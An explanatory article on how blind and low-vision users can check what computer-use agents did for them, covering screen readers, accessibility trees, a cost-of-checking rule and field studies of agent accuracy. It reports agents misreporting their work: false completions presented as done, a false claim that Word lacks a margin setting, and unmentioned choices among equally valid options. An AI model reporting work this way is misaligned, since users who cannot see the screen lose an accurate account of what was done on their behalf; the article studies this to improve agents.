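# How blind and low-vision users can check what a computer-use agent did for them

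## How blind people and GUI agents each operate a computer

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI system that operates ordinary software. It reads the screen, or the structure underneath it, and clicks and types much as a person would. People use these agents to buy goods, fill in forms, make bookings and send messages. Blind and low-vision (BLV) users work by speech, braille or magnification, and an agent can take over tasks that badly built software makes slow or impossible for them. Checking the agent's work is harder for them because a sighted person can watch it happen or glance at the final page, while a blind person often has only the agent's own account of what it did.

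Suppose a blind user asks an agent to buy a ten-inch frying pan from Walmart's website, and some minutes later the agent reports that it has ordered one. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) tested sighted people, BLV people and agents on the first half of this task, adding the pan to the cart. The test counts as complete when the product page of a ten-inch pan is open and the cart button shows one more item, and anyone who can see the screen can confirm both in a second or two. After a purchase, the user also needs to know whether the agent bought a single pan or a set, who the seller is, what it cost, whether the parcel is going to the current address, whether the shop took the order, and took it only once, and whether the agent accepted a trial membership on the way to the checkout. OpenAI already offers purchases of this kind through a wallet, launched in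 November 2026, that lets its personal agents, called Dots, choose products and pay for them. It was at first available to a limited number of US subscribers, as reported in Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026).

### Speech, braille and magnification

A screen reader is software that turns interface content into speech or braille. JAWS and NVDA are the most common ones on Windows, and Apple builds VoiceOver into its computers and phones. Speech delivers one item at a time. WebAIM's *Designing for Screen Reader Compatibility* likens this to an automated telephone menu, which callers have to go through step by step to learn their options. Practiced listeners often set the voice to 300 words a minute or more, but even fast speech doesn't provide the overview a sighted person gets at a glance, such as noticing that the total looks too high or that a warning has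 appeared at the top of the page.

Users make up for this by moving around the page with the keyboard. When a page opens, the screen reader starts at the title and reads downward, but people commonly stop it and explore for themselves, according to TetraLogical's *Browsing with a desktop screen reader* (2021). WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* reports that 67.8% of the 1,780 people who responded in the summer of 2026 (not a controlled sample) would go through the headings first to find something on a long page. Epic Web's *Testing Accessibility with Screen Readers* distinguishes a browse mode, in which keyboard shortcuts jump between headings, links and regions, from a focus mode for forms and other interactive elements. In focus mode those shortcuts are off, and whatever the user types goes to the control with keyboard focus, such as a quantity box.

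A user who wants the price on a checkout page might jump to the heading "Order summary" and move down line by line to the total. If the site's developers made that title large and bold but didn't code it as a heading, the user can't jump to it this way. Some users also read in braille, on a display that raises and lowers pins, usually to form a single line of text. Braille suits prices and order numbers, which are easy to mishear. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, from the winter of 2023–24, 38% of respondents with disabilities used braille output.

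Screen readers depend on the accessibility tree, a structured list of controls, names, roles and states that an application or web page exposes to them. W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2018) defines each node of the tree as representing one element of the interface, such as a push button or a check box. The browser derives the tree from the page's code and, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, gives each object a name, description, role and state. The documentation for Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Chrome, uses the example of a page titled "How old are you?" with one number field and two buttons. A screen reader user moving through it would come to a field named "Age" with the value 42, then to buttons named "Back" and "Next". Whenever part of the tree changes, the browser sends out an event so that the screen reader can announce the change.

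Much of what a sighted person uses is missing from the accessibility tree or arrives in a different order. The reading order follows the code and can differ from the visual layout, as web.dev's *Semantics and navigating content* stresses to developers. A screen reader normally reads nothing aloud for an image without a text description. If a shop puts the words "members' price" in such an image, the screen reader user hears the price but not that it is for members.

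Most people with visual disabilities have low vision rather than blindness, according to W3C's *Visual in Diverse Abilities and Barriers*. Many of them look at the screen with enlarged text, altered colors or a magnifier. A full-screen magnifier set to four times normal size shows one sixteenth of the screen's area, so the user loses context. TetraLogical's *Designing for people with low vision* (2026) therefore asks designers for a clear visual hierarchy, so that users don't have to piece the structure together from fragments. A low-vision user can follow an agent by eye to some extent, but the agent's next click or a change in the price may well fall outside the enlarged part.

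Needs also vary a good deal among people with low vision. Someone with tunnel vision and sharp central sight may want small text so that more words fit into view. A person's best settings can change during the day as their eyes tire, according to W3C's 2016 draft *Accessibility Requirements for People with Low Vision*. Some people with low vision also use screen readers; 18% of the screen reader users in WebAIM's 2026 survey reported low vision.

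### The agent's loop

A GUI agent works in a loop. For the frying pan it runs roughly like this:

1. The user gives a command in ordinary language.
2. The agent's software captures the current state of the screen, as a screenshot, as a text version of the accessibility tree, or as both.
3. The AI model receives the command, the captured state and a history of earlier steps, and chooses an action: click this link, type these words, scroll down.
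4. The software carries out the action. OLLA, a prototype that Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, built for blind users, does so through Microsoft UI Automation, a Windows interface that screen readers also use.
5. The software captures the new state, and the model chooses again.
6. Eventually the model gives a "done" signal with a message for the user. Before that it may pause, which means that it hands a choice or an approval back to the user.

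The "done" signal is another output of the same model, based on the last state that the software captured, and nothing in the basic loop checks the shop's own order system. If the last screenshot came too early, or an error message sat below the visible part of the page, the agent can report an order that never went through. This is a false completion, in which the agent reports a task as done although it was not done, or not done as the user wanted. Agents can also wrongly report that a task is impossible. Kodandaram and colleagues show an agent that had to set a custom margin in Microsoft Word, failed to find the setting and reported that Word had no such option. A sighted user might have spotted the menu. Agents still fail at many everyday tasks, so a user cannot rely on "done" alone.

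How the agent reads the screen also affects how easily a user can check its work. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) describes two main approaches in current systems, raw screenshots and text versions of the accessibility tree. Extracting the tree can be slow and inconsistent between platforms, so some developers have moved toward using screenshots alone. An agent that works from screenshots can click an icon that has no name in the tree, and a user following along with a screen reader will hear only "button". An agent that works from the tree gets much the same information as the user, which makes its steps easier to retrace, but both will miss the "members' price" in the image.

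Some products have used the labels that web developers write for screen readers. OpenAI's browser Atlas used them to interpret the structure of a page, according to *Publishers and Developers*. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* notice.

Whatever input they receive, most agents act as a sighted person does, by pointing, clicking and typing. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues argue that this is why sighted users can easily follow an agent and trade control with it. A screen reader user who takes over halfway first has to find the keyboard focus and work out what has changed since the last page they heard.

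### Local and remote browsers

Where the agent works largely determines whether a blind user can inspect the page at all. Some agents run in a browser on the user's machine. In the ChatGPT desktop app, the user and the agent can see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A Chrome extension is available for tasks that need the user's existing sign-ins and open tabs. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent acts in the user's local Edge browser, where the session and cookies stay.

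When the agent uses a local browser, the page's accessibility tree is on the user's machine. The user can switch to the tab, jump to the order summary and read it without relying on the agent's description, if the site's developers coded the page properly and the app passes the tree to the screen reader.

Sharing a page with an agent is awkward because the agent often changes what is on the screen. Respondents to WebAIM's earlier survey ranked screens that change unexpectedly as the fourth most troublesome thing on the web. An agent can instead work in background tabs, as OpenAI's coding agent Codex does in Chrome, according to Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows*. The user can then carry on undisturbed, but probably also hears less of what the agent is doing.

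Other agents work on a remote computer. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer. The company's cloud browser also runs remotely and keeps working after the user has closed their computer (OpenAI, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*). The user follows progress in the conversation and can ask for a link to take control.

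If a provider streams the remote browser as images, the user's screen reader has no headings, fields or buttons to find, because the accessibility tree is on the remote computer. Some screen readers can run text recognition on an image, which may recover a price but is a poor way to learn which boxes are ticked. A provider could send the tree along with the images. OpenAI's help page gives no details of how the take-over view reaches the user or whether a screen reader can read it.

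A remote browser also has its own cookies and sign-ins. Once a shop has saved an order to the user's account, the user can sign in on their own computer and read the order with a screen reader. But a half-filled form exists only in the remote session, as does the cart of a customer who has not signed in. The steps just before payment are therefore the hardest to inspect for a blind user who receives the session as an image stream.

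### What there is to check, and when

To be sure that the frying pan purchase went right, the user has to establish four things:

- Whether the agent understood the request. Ten inches may be the width of the rim or of the base, and a search for frying pans also turns up lids and sets.
- Which choices and defaults it filled in. The user named a size and a shop. The agent or the website settled the brand, the seller, the price, the quantity, the delivery speed and the address.
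- Whether the commit action took effect. This is the step that gives a task its effect, here the press on "Place order". A declined card or an expired session can stop the order at that point.
- What else changed. The agent may have saved a card, signed the user up for a newsletter, or bought something that was already in the cart.

Not all of these are open to inspection at the same time.

| To be checked | Before the task | During the task, up to the commit action | After the task |
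|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the request | The agent's restatement of the request | The product page that the agent opened | The item named in the order |
| Choices and defaults | Limits that the user sets, such as a top price | Seller, price, quantity and address on the checkout page | The same details in the order |
| Effect of the commit action | Nothing to check yet | Nothing to check yet | The order in the shop's account, the shop's email, the bank's alert |
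| Other changes | What was in the cart at the start | Boxes that the site ticked in advance, offers along the way | Cart, memberships, saved cards and addresses |

A restatement before the task can catch a misunderstanding with little effort, but it covers only what the agent plans to attempt. Most of the choices depend on what the shop has in stock, so they haven't been made yet. The last page before the commit action shows the item, the price and the address together, before the user has spent anything. This is also the natural point for a confirmation, a request that the user approve a stated action, and OpenAI designs its cloud browser to ask for one before payments and bookings. If the user has left the agent to work in the background, these pauses may be the only chance to check its work during the task. The user then approves the agent's description of the checkout page, which will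 be wrong if the agent has misread the page.

No one can confirm that the order went through until afterwards, and the agent's last screenshot is weak evidence even for people who can see it. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page on the cloud browser, from July 2026, warned that the final screenshot could be blank even though the task had succeeded, and told users to check the linked source or result before trying again. A user who took the blank image for a failure might have ordered a second pan. The shop's email or the bank's alert is an independent record because it comes from a system other than the agent, and it arrives as ordinary text that a screen reader can read.

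Unwanted changes are harder to find because no single page lists them. The user has to think of where something might have changed, check the cart, account settings and saved payment methods separately, and remember what was there before. How much a late discovery matters depends on the task. A shop will often cancel an order for a frying pan within the hour, but an email sent to the wrong person usually can't be recalled, so nearly all the useful checking of messages has to happen before the agent presses Send.

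## The argument that checking costs a blind user more

A blind user usually needs more time than a sighted one to find out what an agent did, and is more likely to miss a mistake. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) base a broad criticism of current agents on this difference in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that developers design and test agents on the assumption that users interact by sight, can check the agent's work with little effort, and can put up with some trial and error. A sighted buyer who sees an unwanted set of three pans in the cart can remove it and tell the agent to try again. A blind buyer may not find out until the parcel arrives, and then has to arrange a return, possibly on a website that works badly with a screen reader.

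Hu and colleagues trace several kinds of failure to these assumptions. An agent may act on wrong information without showing any doubt, which they call a silent failure. It may invent a plausible detail when it lacks evidence, such as the dose on a blurred medicine label. It may book a ride to an address that nobody has confirmed, or keep asking the user about minor details. Or it may talk so much that the user can't pick out what matters. These problems make one another worse, because people who have caught an agent inventing things start checking everything it tells them and have less attention left for the statements that matter.

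### What the 778 task instances show

The paper's evidence is a review of 417 publications from 2012 to 2025 in computer vision, generative AI, robotics and human-computer interaction. Hu and colleagues broke the tasks they found into 778 instances and sorted them by the constraints each task involves and by how tasks depend on one another. They counted 253 instances about moving around safely, 293 about reading, 91 about recognizing and handling objects, and 141 in which someone asks a question about a scene. Only 100 of the 778, all in the reading group, concern web pages, emails, PDFs and application interfaces, where a GUI agent would work.

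The abstract of *Position* on the conference's website describes the 778 instances as real-world assistance, but the full paper more accurately describes them as coming from prior work. Each task is in the collection because a researcher wrote about it, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may underrepresent what blind people do outside research settings.

The 778 instances also can't support their argument that larger models won't fix the failures, or their suggestion that many failures come from wrong assumptions about the user rather than from a lack of competence. The coding covers what people needed done. It doesn't record how often an agent failed or whether newer models failed less often than older ones, and the earliest publications appeared ten years before ChatGPT. Some of the other work they cite does measure performance. In a 2024 test by He, Pundlik and Luo,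 for instance, ChatGPT often gave wrong short-range walking directions, including in cases where it should have recognized that it lacked the evidence. But that test covered only one model at one time, on a street. Testing the claim about better models would require giving blind users successive models for the same tasks and counting the errors that got past them.

The remaining argument is a reasonable one from principle. An agent can become good at a wide range of tasks and still suit some of its users badly. Hu and colleagues add that greater confidence and autonomy, which developers tend to regard as progress, can make things worse for people who can't detect the agent's errors.

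### What accessibility alignment asks for

The proposed remedy is "accessibility alignment", which means matching an agent's goals, behavior and tests to the abilities and circumstances of blind users. Developers would count a task as a success only if the critical details were right and the user could recover from an error. The agent would give short, structured messages and ask for confirmation in a form that works without sight. When it was unsure, it would pause, ask for more evidence or decline to act. After release, developers would keep logs, collect corrections from users and rerun the dangerous cases before each update.

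Hu and colleagues apply this to walking directions and medicine labels, but not to any task on a computer screen. On a medicine label, they treat the dose and frequency as critical fields. If the photograph is blurred, or two readings of a number conflict, the agent has to ask for another photograph or send the user to a pharmacist. Developers, who now measure general reading accuracy, would instead measure how often the agent gets the critical fields right and how well it judges when to abstain. A similar shopping agent might treat the price, seller, quantity and address as critical, and stop if the checkout page left any of them unclear.

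Hu and colleagues answer the objection that this is a job for interface designers by arguing that overconfidence and excessive autonomy arise in how an agent makes decisions, before the interface comes into play. They are right that even a well-designed spoken message can't undo a purchase the agent made without asking. But a good interface can make a check much shorter, and the length of the check matters a great deal.

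### When a check is worth making

A simple rule captures the trade-off. Checking a task pays when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that a task the agent reported as done is in fact wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that a check can be expected to prevent. Dividing c by q × d gives the smallest loss at which checking is worth the trouble. All three of Hu and colleagues' assumptions have a place in the rule: sight keeps d high, cheap verification means a low c, and tolerable trial and error means a small L.

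Suppose, for illustration, that a sighted user checks with a five-second glance and catches 95% of errors, while a blind user needs three minutes with a screen reader and catches 60%. Both value their time at $20 an hour. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found clear execution failures in roughly 23% of the tasks an agent had reported as complete, so the first value of q is 0.23. The second is 0.02, for a much more reliable agent.

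| | Cost of the check (c) | Chance of finding an error (d) | Checking pays above this loss if q = 0.23 | Checking pays above this loss if q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted user, 5 seconds | $0.03 | 0.95 | $0.13 | $1.46 |
| Blind user, 3 minutes | $1.00 | 0.60 | $7.25 | $83.33 |

With the less reliable agent, the blind user should check anything that could cost more than about $7. With the more reliable one, the threshold rises to about $83, so it makes sense not to check a $30 frying pan. The sighted user's threshold also rises, from about $0.13 to about $1.50, but the pan is still worth a glance.

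Over a hundred $30 purchases, the less reliable agent gets 23 wrong. Both users check, and the blind user misses about nine errors while the sighted user misses about one. The more reliable agent gets two wrong, but the blind user no longer checks and so misses both. The sighted user still checks and misses one error in a thousand purchases.

So the better agent cuts the blind user's uncaught errors from nine to two, but the blind user now has twenty times as many as the sighted user, up from eight times. This supports a modest version of what Hu and colleagues claim. Better models reduce the harm, but they don't by themselves reduce the verification asymmetry, which is the extra time and effort a blind user needs to make the same check as a sighted user.

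An error rate of 0.02 is also a demanding standard for long tasks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models a similar trade-off for tasks with many steps, but considers only time. It points out that an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will get only about 35% of ten-step tasks right. To get 98% of them right, the agent would have to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

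The rule assumes that users know q, and they learn it mostly by checking. At q = 0.02, a blind user who checked one task in ten would find an error about once in 830 tasks. If a shop redesigned its website and q went back up to 0.23, the same user would still find only about one error in 70 tasks, and could keep trusting the agent for a long time. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues expect that as errors become rare, occasional checks will serve less to catch them than to keep people's trust in line with how the agent performs.

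People seem to weigh effort against reward in roughly this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer of its wrong answers when its explanations were easier to follow, and also when a correct answer earned them more money. The effort was in tracing a path through a maze, so the results are evidence about the reasoning behind the rule, not about the figures above. Sighted people also skip checks that would take very little effort, which the rule doesn't predict.

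### How large the gap is

In the table, the blind user's threshold is 57 times the sighted user's for any value of q and any hourly value of time. Most of that difference comes from allowing the sighted user only a five-second glance. A glance at the cart doesn't cover the seller, the address or the bank alert, so a sighted person who wanted to be sure of those would also need longer. Zhou and colleagues' participants, who compared screenshots with a list of the agent's actions, spent about 32 seconds per task on confirmation.

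Measured time differences between blind and sighted people are much smaller than three minutes versus five seconds. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues had eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision (BLV) people do 60 everyday computer tasks. Sighted participants averaged 92 seconds per task and BLV participants 211, or 2.28 times as long. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind people spent 106 seconds going through search results and sighted people spent 36. For charts, *Rich Screen Reader Experiences for Accessible Data Visualization* (2022) cites a study in which screen reader users spent 211% more time than others and were 61% less accurate. These times are all for doing or reading something, not for checking an agent's work.

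If the sighted check takes 32 seconds, the blind one takes 2.28 times as long, and d is unchanged, the thresholds at q = 0.02 are about $9 and $34. Their ratio drops from 57 to less than 4. A gap remains, but nobody should quote the ratio of 57 as a finding.

There are also good reasons to expect a lower d. *Coral* (Kanchi, So and Gajos, 2026) describes how screen reader users work out what has changed on a page. After pressing a button, they know what change to expect and can look for it. They can miss changes they didn't cause until they explore the page again, and if they can't find something, they may not know whether it is absent or the screen reader can't read it. When an agent does the clicking, none of the changes result from the user's own actions.

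Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues observed that BLV participants working by hand compensated for this by waiting for the speech to finish and then often repeating an action to confirm its outcome. Sighted participants rarely did so. Users can't check this way when an agent acts for them, and it was never an option for purchases, because repeating one would place a second order.

The value of d also depends on what the user has to check against. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues with eight participants, the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In one case, the agent listed a click on July 4 as a start date, but the screenshot showed July 9. Someone who has only the list can't catch that error however carefully they listen, so d is zero for that check.

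### Whether checking is still easier than doing

AI researchers use a similar phrase, "asymmetry of verification", for a different comparison. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Instagram took a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site is working. Wei compares the effort of checking a task with the effort of doing it, whereas the verification asymmetry compares the effort two people need to make the same check.

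The Instagram example depends on looking at the site. A blind layperson would have to go through it item by item to find out whether it works, and could still miss a picture that failed to load. Checking stops being quicker than doing the task when it means going back over the same pages. Peng and colleagues had four BLV participants compare an agent with a screen reader alone on tasks that they had earlier tried to automate. The agent took 42 seconds per task and the screen reader 217. A three-minute check would bring the agent's total to 222 seconds, so anyone who could reliably do the task by hand would save no time by using the agent. Wei allows for cases like this, noting that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

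Where the evidence is purely visual, such as the color of a pan, a blind user can't make the check alone.

Wei's observation holds up much better when the result comes as short text, such as an order number, a total and a delivery address. He also notes that some preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. A user can prepare a key by deciding beforehand to order one ten-inch pan, for under $30, sent to the home address, and then compare the shop's email with these details. If that check took 30 seconds instead of three minutes and still caught 60% of errors, the threshold at q = 0.02 would fall from $83 to about $14.

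Wei also argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In training, though, a program can often do the checking. It can count the items in a cart almost instantly, so developers can train agents to shop well whether or not a blind buyer can confirm the result. If Wei is right, q may keep falling for tasks like this while c and d stay the same.

### The case that blind users have the advantage

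In *Native Speakers*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Lamb (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. Lamb, a solutions architect who works with the American Council of the Blind on AI projects, argues that language models work through language, as blind computer users have had to do for decades. A screen reader leaves the user to decide what matters, while a language model can answer "What's on this page that matters to me?" in speech. He describes a blind professional who talks through his ideas with an AI on the way to work and arrives with a finished document.

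Software is also changing in ways that favor this view. MCP Apps, small interfaces that services can show inside an AI assistant, can now describe their state and operations as structured functions that an agent can call. WebMCP, a browser standard from Google and Microsoft that is in early preview in Chrome, lets websites do the same. An agent then doesn't need to read the screen, and the most dependable way to use the software is nonvisual from the start. Companies are paying for this work because they want agents to use their products, and Lamb points out that accessibility has never had that kind of funding.

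Applied to checking, the strongest form of his argument is that a blind user can simply ask a question, such as who the seller is or whether there is a delivery charge. Suppose this takes 20 seconds and the answer exposes 30% of errors, half as many as the three-minute check. At q = 0.02, asking is worthwhile whenever more than about $19 is at stake, even though it misses most errors. The three-minute check is worthwhile above about $83, but it is the better choice only above about $150.

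An agent that misread the checkout page may well repeat the misreading when asked. If questioning exposes only 5% of errors, the $19 becomes $111 and the advantage is gone. This objection applies fully to an agent that answers from memory, but much less to one that reopens the shop's order page and reads out the text.

A user also has to think of the question, and being fluent in conversation doesn't help with a fault they have no reason to suspect. Lamb himself describes a blind developer who built an accessibility tool with an AI that gave feedback at every step. When the developer demonstrated the tool for GitHub, a sighted colleague told him that the bottom half of the letters was cut off. The AI had access to that information all along but never mentioned it.

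Lamb's hopes for structured functions depend on developers exposing everything a sighted user can do. The web's record isn't encouraging. Kanchi and colleagues cite WebAIM's 2026 survey of a million home pages, in which 95.9% had detectable violations of the accessibility guidelines, up from 94.8% a year earlier. According to WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility*, the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1. Developers meanwhile used 27% more ARIA, code meant to make changing content accessible, and pages with more of it tended to have more errors.

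Shops have a stronger motive this time, because a shop that agents can't use will lose sales. That motive probably applies more to functions for buying things than to those for reviewing or canceling an order. And if only the agent reads what the shop's function returns and then rewords it, the user again has to rely on the agent. To avoid that, the shop's text would have to reach the user unaltered.

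### Inaccessible sites and other people's help

A blind person deciding whether to use an agent is choosing between the agent, doing the task with a screen reader, and getting help from someone who can see. Comparing blind users with sighted users is wrong for that decision because using the agent as a sighted person isn't one of the options.

Working by hand often fails. In Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' study, the BLV participants completed 84.6% of the tasks and the sighted ones 99.2%. None of the eight BLV participants managed to record a selected area of the screen, which all eight sighted participants did by dragging the mouse. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that newer ones now far outperform, completed 78.3% of the same tasks. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, participants completed 25% of the tasks with a screen reader alone and 40% with an agent. But success rates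 don't show whether people know that a task has failed. Those who run out of time or can't find a button when working by hand know it and can look for another way, while a false completion by an agent gives them no reason to.

Sighted help brings its own problems. In *Revamp* (2021), a study of online shopping, 80% of the BLV participants turned to sighted people, including relatives, other customers and paid video services. They had to trust the helper's judgment about products. One said that waiting for a helper took longer than delivery, and another didn't always want people to know what he was buying. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), on identity checks for government services, describes how such help exposes passwords, health records and financial data to third parties and risks exploitation by caregivers. Kanchi and colleagues note that concerns about privacy, independence and accuracy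 have led many BLV people to use AI tools instead.

A blind user can't easily check what a human helper did either, but a helper differs from current agents in some respects. *Conversations for Vision* (2018) examined Aira, a service that connects blind people with trained sighted assistants by video, and found a continual back and forth in which each side supplied what the other lacked. A person is also unlikely to make the same mistakes as the agent. Someone who has used an agent to book an expensive flight can ask a relative to read out the dates on the booking, without handing over a card number or password.

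Given the alternatives, using an agent without checking its work is justified for small tasks. By Peng and colleagues' times, an agent saves 175 seconds per task, worth about 97 cents at $20 an hour. At q = 0.02, that saving outweighs the risk if an error would cost less than about $49, even for someone who never makes a mistake by hand. The limit is higher for a person who can't complete the task without help. Easier checks would raise it further, enough to justify using an agent for flights, bank transfers and official forms.

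## Field studies: what agents reported and what they had done

The 23% failure rate used above comes from a field study that Peng and colleagues ran before they built Morae, an agent that pauses so that blind users can make choices. For a week they recorded what an agent told four blind or low-vision people and what it had done. By their stricter count, the agent was wrong in 61% of the cases it reported as completed. The figures differ so much because many requests left details unspecified, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an agent that chooses them itself has made an error.

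### One week on the web

The four participants were an accountant, a teacher, a software engineer and a school administrator, aged 29 to 50. Two were totally blind and two legally blind, and none had used a GUI agent before. They installed a Chrome extension that Peng and colleagues had adapted from the open-source agent TaxyAI. The extension ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and used a simplified version of the page's code and a screenshot as input. It kept a numbered list of its steps for the user to read.

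The agent had a standing instruction to get the user's approval before any final step with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message. It could add items to a cart without asking. The shopping tasks therefore provide little evidence about orders, though they provide a lot about carts.

Participants typed 638 queries during the week. Of these, 22 were greetings or compliments to the agent, 12 asked what a program could do, and 28 asked for something impossible, such as booking a hotel on the retailer Target's website. The other 576 were feasible tasks on 40 platforms, including shops, travel sites, email, calendars and document editors. Tasks that the agent reported as completed took it an average of 4.5 steps.

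The agent reported 484 of the 576 tasks as completed and did not finish the other 92. Two annotators then compared its reports with the screenshots, the logs and the original requests.

| What the annotators found | Tasks | Share of the 484 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did what the user asked | 189 | 39.0% |
| The agent failed to carry out the request | 113 | 23.3% |
| The request lacked details, and the agent left fields empty or kept the defaults | 107 | 22.1% |
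| Several options fitted the request, and the agent picked one | 75 | 15.5% |

Peng and colleagues count only the top row as accurate, which gives 39%. Counting the 182 ambiguous cases in the bottom two rows as accurate too gives 371 of 484, or 77%. Leaving them out gives 189 of 302, or 63%.

The strict count is too harsh on the agent. Annotators marked a task as accurate only if a single option matched the request, so an agent that had to choose was counted as wrong even if it chose what the user would have chosen. A user who asks for the cheapest item and gets one of three at the same low price has received what they asked for, but a user who asks for a flight and gets whatever date the website had filled in probably has not. Accepting the 75 cases with several valid options and rejecting the 107 with missing details raises the agent's accuracy to 55%. Even this count is a little strict,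 because the 107 include requests such as the "best chocolate", where the agent's pick may have been good.

The 113 execution failures are much less open to dispute. In one, the agent was supposed to add the cheapest item to the cart and reported success without sorting the results by price. Including the 92 unfinished tasks, the agent plainly failed at 205 tasks. It presented 55% of these as completed, so a user who relied on the agent to announce its failures would have missed those.

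### Choices that the user never heard about

One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water on Target's website. Three flavors had the same price but different ratings. The agent added one to the cart and didn't mention the others.

This case is unusual because everything in the cart is correct. The cart holds a sweetened sparkling water at the lowest price available, and the user could read every line of it, and later of the shop's order email, and find nothing wrong. Only the search results show that there were other flavors, and the user would need a reason to go back to those results. A sighted shopper watching the agent would probably have seen the other bottles in passing.

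In another example, the agent booked a flight from San Francisco to Austin using the website's default date, travel class and number of passengers. The booking page would normally show all three, so a user who thought to check the date could catch the error before paying.

After the week, Peng and colleagues interviewed each participant about six of that person's own tasks, three of them ambiguous. They report that in 95% of the ambiguous cases, participants had not realized that more than one valid option existed. But four people with three ambiguous tasks each make twelve cases, and the closest possible figure is 92% (eleven of twelve). The paper doesn't explain what else the percentage might refer to, so it is safer to conclude only that these four people were nearly always unaware of the alternatives. When they did notice something, it was usually that the agent had used the default for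 a detail they had left out, such as the time of a meeting.

One of the totally blind participants said that without the interview she wouldn't have known about the equally priced products. She wanted the agent to point out such differences and ask her.

Participants also had trouble recognizing plain failures. The main tool they had been given for checking the agent was a list of steps that the agent itself had written. The list seldom showed accurately whether a task had succeeded, and several tasks looked complete when they weren't. Participants asked for sounds or short messages while the agent worked and a clear confirmation at the end.

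Color is particularly hard to confirm. One participant wanted a slide with a light purple background, a favorite color from before losing their sight. Peng and colleagues show Operator, a GUI agent OpenAI introduced in 2025, reporting that it had changed a slide's background to purple when the slide was light blue. A screen reader user could go through all the text on that slide without hearing any sign of the error.

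### Three weeks on the desktop

The diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues covers desktop programs instead of websites and is about twice the size. Eight blind people aged 24 to 68, half JAWS users and half NVDA users, installed the OLLA agent on their own Windows computers. For three weeks they gave it tasks in twelve applications, most often Word and Excel. OLLA gave audio feedback after every action and again when the model decided the task was done.

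The researchers encouraged participants to issue at least ten commands a day. Participants issued 1,258 in total, or about seven and a half per person per day. They may have issued some mainly to meet the target rather than because they needed the task done, and many commands were similar. Kodandaram and colleagues group them into 304 different tasks, counting a 4-by-4 table and a 15-by-15 table as the same one.

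Four annotators did each task by hand to find the fewest steps it required. They then judged whether the agent had finished it, completed at least one required step, or failed. During the study, OLLA ran on the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Afterwards, the researchers gave the same commands to four other models, opening a fresh copy of the application each time.

| Model | Finished | Partly finished | Failed |
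|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The stronger models failed outright about half as often as the weakest one, or less, but all five left about a third of the tasks partly finished (middle column). These failures are likely to be the hardest for a blind user to catch, since something in the document did change. When GPT-5 left a task partly finished, it had completed 68% of the required steps on average.

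These percentages describe what the agents did, not what they reported. Kodandaram and colleagues don't say how many unsuccessful attempts ended with a "done" signal, so their study provides no rate of false completions. To compare its 52.5% with the results of Peng and colleagues' earlier study, one has to use all 576 feasible tasks in that study. The web agent got 33% of them right by the strict count and 64% if the ambiguous cases count as successes.

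### Failures that are hard to hear

In 89 of GPT-5's 431 partly finished tasks, the agent missed one of the user's requirements. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, agents sometimes changed only the font. One agent, asked for a footer with a centered page number, inserted the number but aligned it to the right. The user hears feedback about the steps the agent takes, but not about those it leaves out. Someone who suspects the error can find it quickly, because screen readers will read out the font, size and alignment on request. It is harder to remember every part of the request and check each one.

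Agents also stopped just before the step that would complete the task. In one case the user wanted to save a Word file as a PDF. The agent opened the export options and selected PDF, but never pressed the Save button. Each step it took was correct, so a user following the audio feedback had little reason to doubt the result. A user can easily check this without relying on the agent by looking for the new file in the folder.

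A report that something can't be done, such as the false one about Word's custom margins, is much harder to check. The user has to search the menus, which is the work they had hoped to avoid, and failing to find the setting doesn't prove that it is missing. A user who believes the agent may never look for the setting again. Kodandaram and colleagues attribute 128 of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts to controls that the agent could reach only through other menus or dialogs. They don't say how often the agent then reported that the control didn't exist.

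One spreadsheet command was to put the average of cells B2 through B10 in D2, and agents sometimes produced an incomplete or incorrect formula. A formula with the wrong range still gives a number that sounds normal when read aloud, so the user has to read the formula itself to catch the error.

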